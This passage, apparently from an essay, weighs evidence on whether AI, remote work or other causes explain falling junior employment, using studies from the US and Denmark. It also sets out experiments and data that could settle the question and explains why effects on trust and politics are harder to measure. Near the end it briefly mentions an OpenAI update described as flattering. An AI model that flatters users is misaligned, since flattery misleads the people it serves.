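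Jobs that people can't do from home help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work. Among bank tellers, receptionists and similar workers, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find slower employment growth for young people where AI exposure is higher. Using records of how people use Claude, they also find that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had Claude do tasks for them, with no similar decline where users mostly had it help with their own work. We would expect this difference if AI were reducing young people's employment, and it is hard to see why remote work would cause it.

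Education is a bigger problem for the AI explanation. When the researchers allowed for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point difference shrank to 9 points and was only weakly significant. In another sample of firms, it shrank from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. The pandemic may have disrupted graduates' education and made them less attractive to employers. But AI may also replace the knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

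### Countries and firms

In all four countries Lambert and Schindler studied, the junior share of new hires fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. This suggests a common cause, but remote work, AI and higher interest rates reached all four countries at about the same time.

Denmark provides a more direct test because researchers there know who adopted AI. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, linked their answers to official employment records, and compared how earnings and hours changed with the adoption of chatbots. In an updated version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report that most employers in these occupations had launched chatbot initiatives and that many workers had new tasks. Yet they found no effect on earnings or hours,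 and could rule out any larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. The earlier version reports the same for early-career jobs.

The Danish results stop around the end of 2024, and the American gap has widened since. This difference in timing can't fully explain why the Danish and American results differ, because the gap in ADP's records had already reached 13 points by 2024. Danish employers may have responded to AI differently, or much of the early American gap may have had another cause.

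Evidence from American firms that adopted AI is less reassuring. Lambert and Schindler describe a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for people to integrate AI. Junior employment declined at those firms, mainly because they hired fewer people. Lambert and Schindler took a similar approach to remote work, matching firms by the kinds of jobs they had. Firms that had advertised remote or hybrid posts in 2021 and 2022 later cut juniors' share of hires, and of advertised jobs, by about one percentage point more than the others.

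Neither comparison is an experiment, and the same firms may appear in both groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that took up remote work were more likely to adopt AI later. Deming suggests in his newsletter that this is because remote work split junior jobs into separate routine tasks that AI could then do.

If that is right, there may be no correct answer to how much of the decline is due to AI. Suppose the junior share falls by 1 point in firms that adopt only AI, by 2 in firms that adopt only remote work, and by 6 in firms that adopt both. Three of those 6 points occur only when the two causes combine, and any rule for dividing those three between AI and remote work is arbitrary. A firm could still ask the more practical question of how many juniors it would hire if it gave up either AI or remote work.

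The evidence so far suggests that AI explains part of the widening since 2022, but it can't show whether that part is large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their findings are descriptive and do not estimate a causal effect. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end in 2025.

### The data that would settle it

ADP removes firms' names from the data it gives researchers, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't match employment records to information about which firms use AI. They compared states instead, and found the sharpest declines where people use Claude most. But those states may also have more remote work. Researchers need records that combine the date each firm introduced AI, what it used AI for, its remote-work rules, and each employee's age and job.

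Employment records also can't be used to classify the exposure of graduates who never find work, because they have no occupation. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring a graduate's exposure from the jobs that earlier graduates in the same subject went into. An unemployed accountancy graduate can then count as exposed to AI even though she has never worked as an accountant.

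An experiment would be better still. A company with 400 branches could randomly choose 200 to get an AI system in January 2027, and keep its rules on remote work the same everywhere. If AI reduces jobs for young workers, then by the end of 2028 the branches with the system should employ at least, say, 5% fewer 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs than the branches without it. If they don't, the claim fails for that company and that system.

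The company would need to check that the branches with AI hadn't taken work from the others. If 10 junior jobs move from one branch to another, the difference between the branches grows by 20, even though no job was lost. An experiment inside one company also can't show whether cheaper services lead its customers to hire more people, so researchers would still need national employment figures.

### Why trust and democratic life have no comparable record

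Even without that experiment, AI's effect on employment is easier to test than most of its possible harms. Firms must keep accurate records to pay people, so researchers can look up employment from years before ChatGPT. Occupations that AI has hardly affected give a rough idea of what would have happened without it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* also publishes updated figures, so people who disagree about the cause can test their explanations against the same data.

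To test whether chatbots make citizens trust each other less, researchers have to use surveys, because no office records each loss of trust. If 40% of 1,000 people say that most others can be trusted, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points. A change between two such surveys would have to exceed about 4 points before it was unlikely to be chance. Surveys of 100,000 people could detect a much smaller change, but would still not show its cause.

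To measure how chatbots affect national politics, researchers would need a comparison group that chatbots had not affected. They can compare cleaners with programmers to study effects on jobs, but not effects on national politics, because changes in national politics affect both groups. Comparing towns within a country has the same problem. Researchers could compare countries with different levels of AI use, but there are few countries to compare, and they also differ in their parties, media and economies.

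It is also harder to agree on what counts as damage. A fall in junior jobs is bad for most people who want one, though some may find better work. Lower trust in a government may be a harm, or it may mean that citizens have learned that their ministers are corrupt. A score for "trust" would fall in both cases. Researchers would have to specify in advance which institution they meant and how they would judge whether it deserved trust.

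Researchers could still collect some of this evidence by interviewing the same people several times a year and, with their consent, recording how much they use AI and for what. A region-by-region release, which could also have tested OpenAI's flattering update, would give them a comparison group. They would have to start interviewing before the release, because people can't reliably remember two years later how much they trusted their neighbours.
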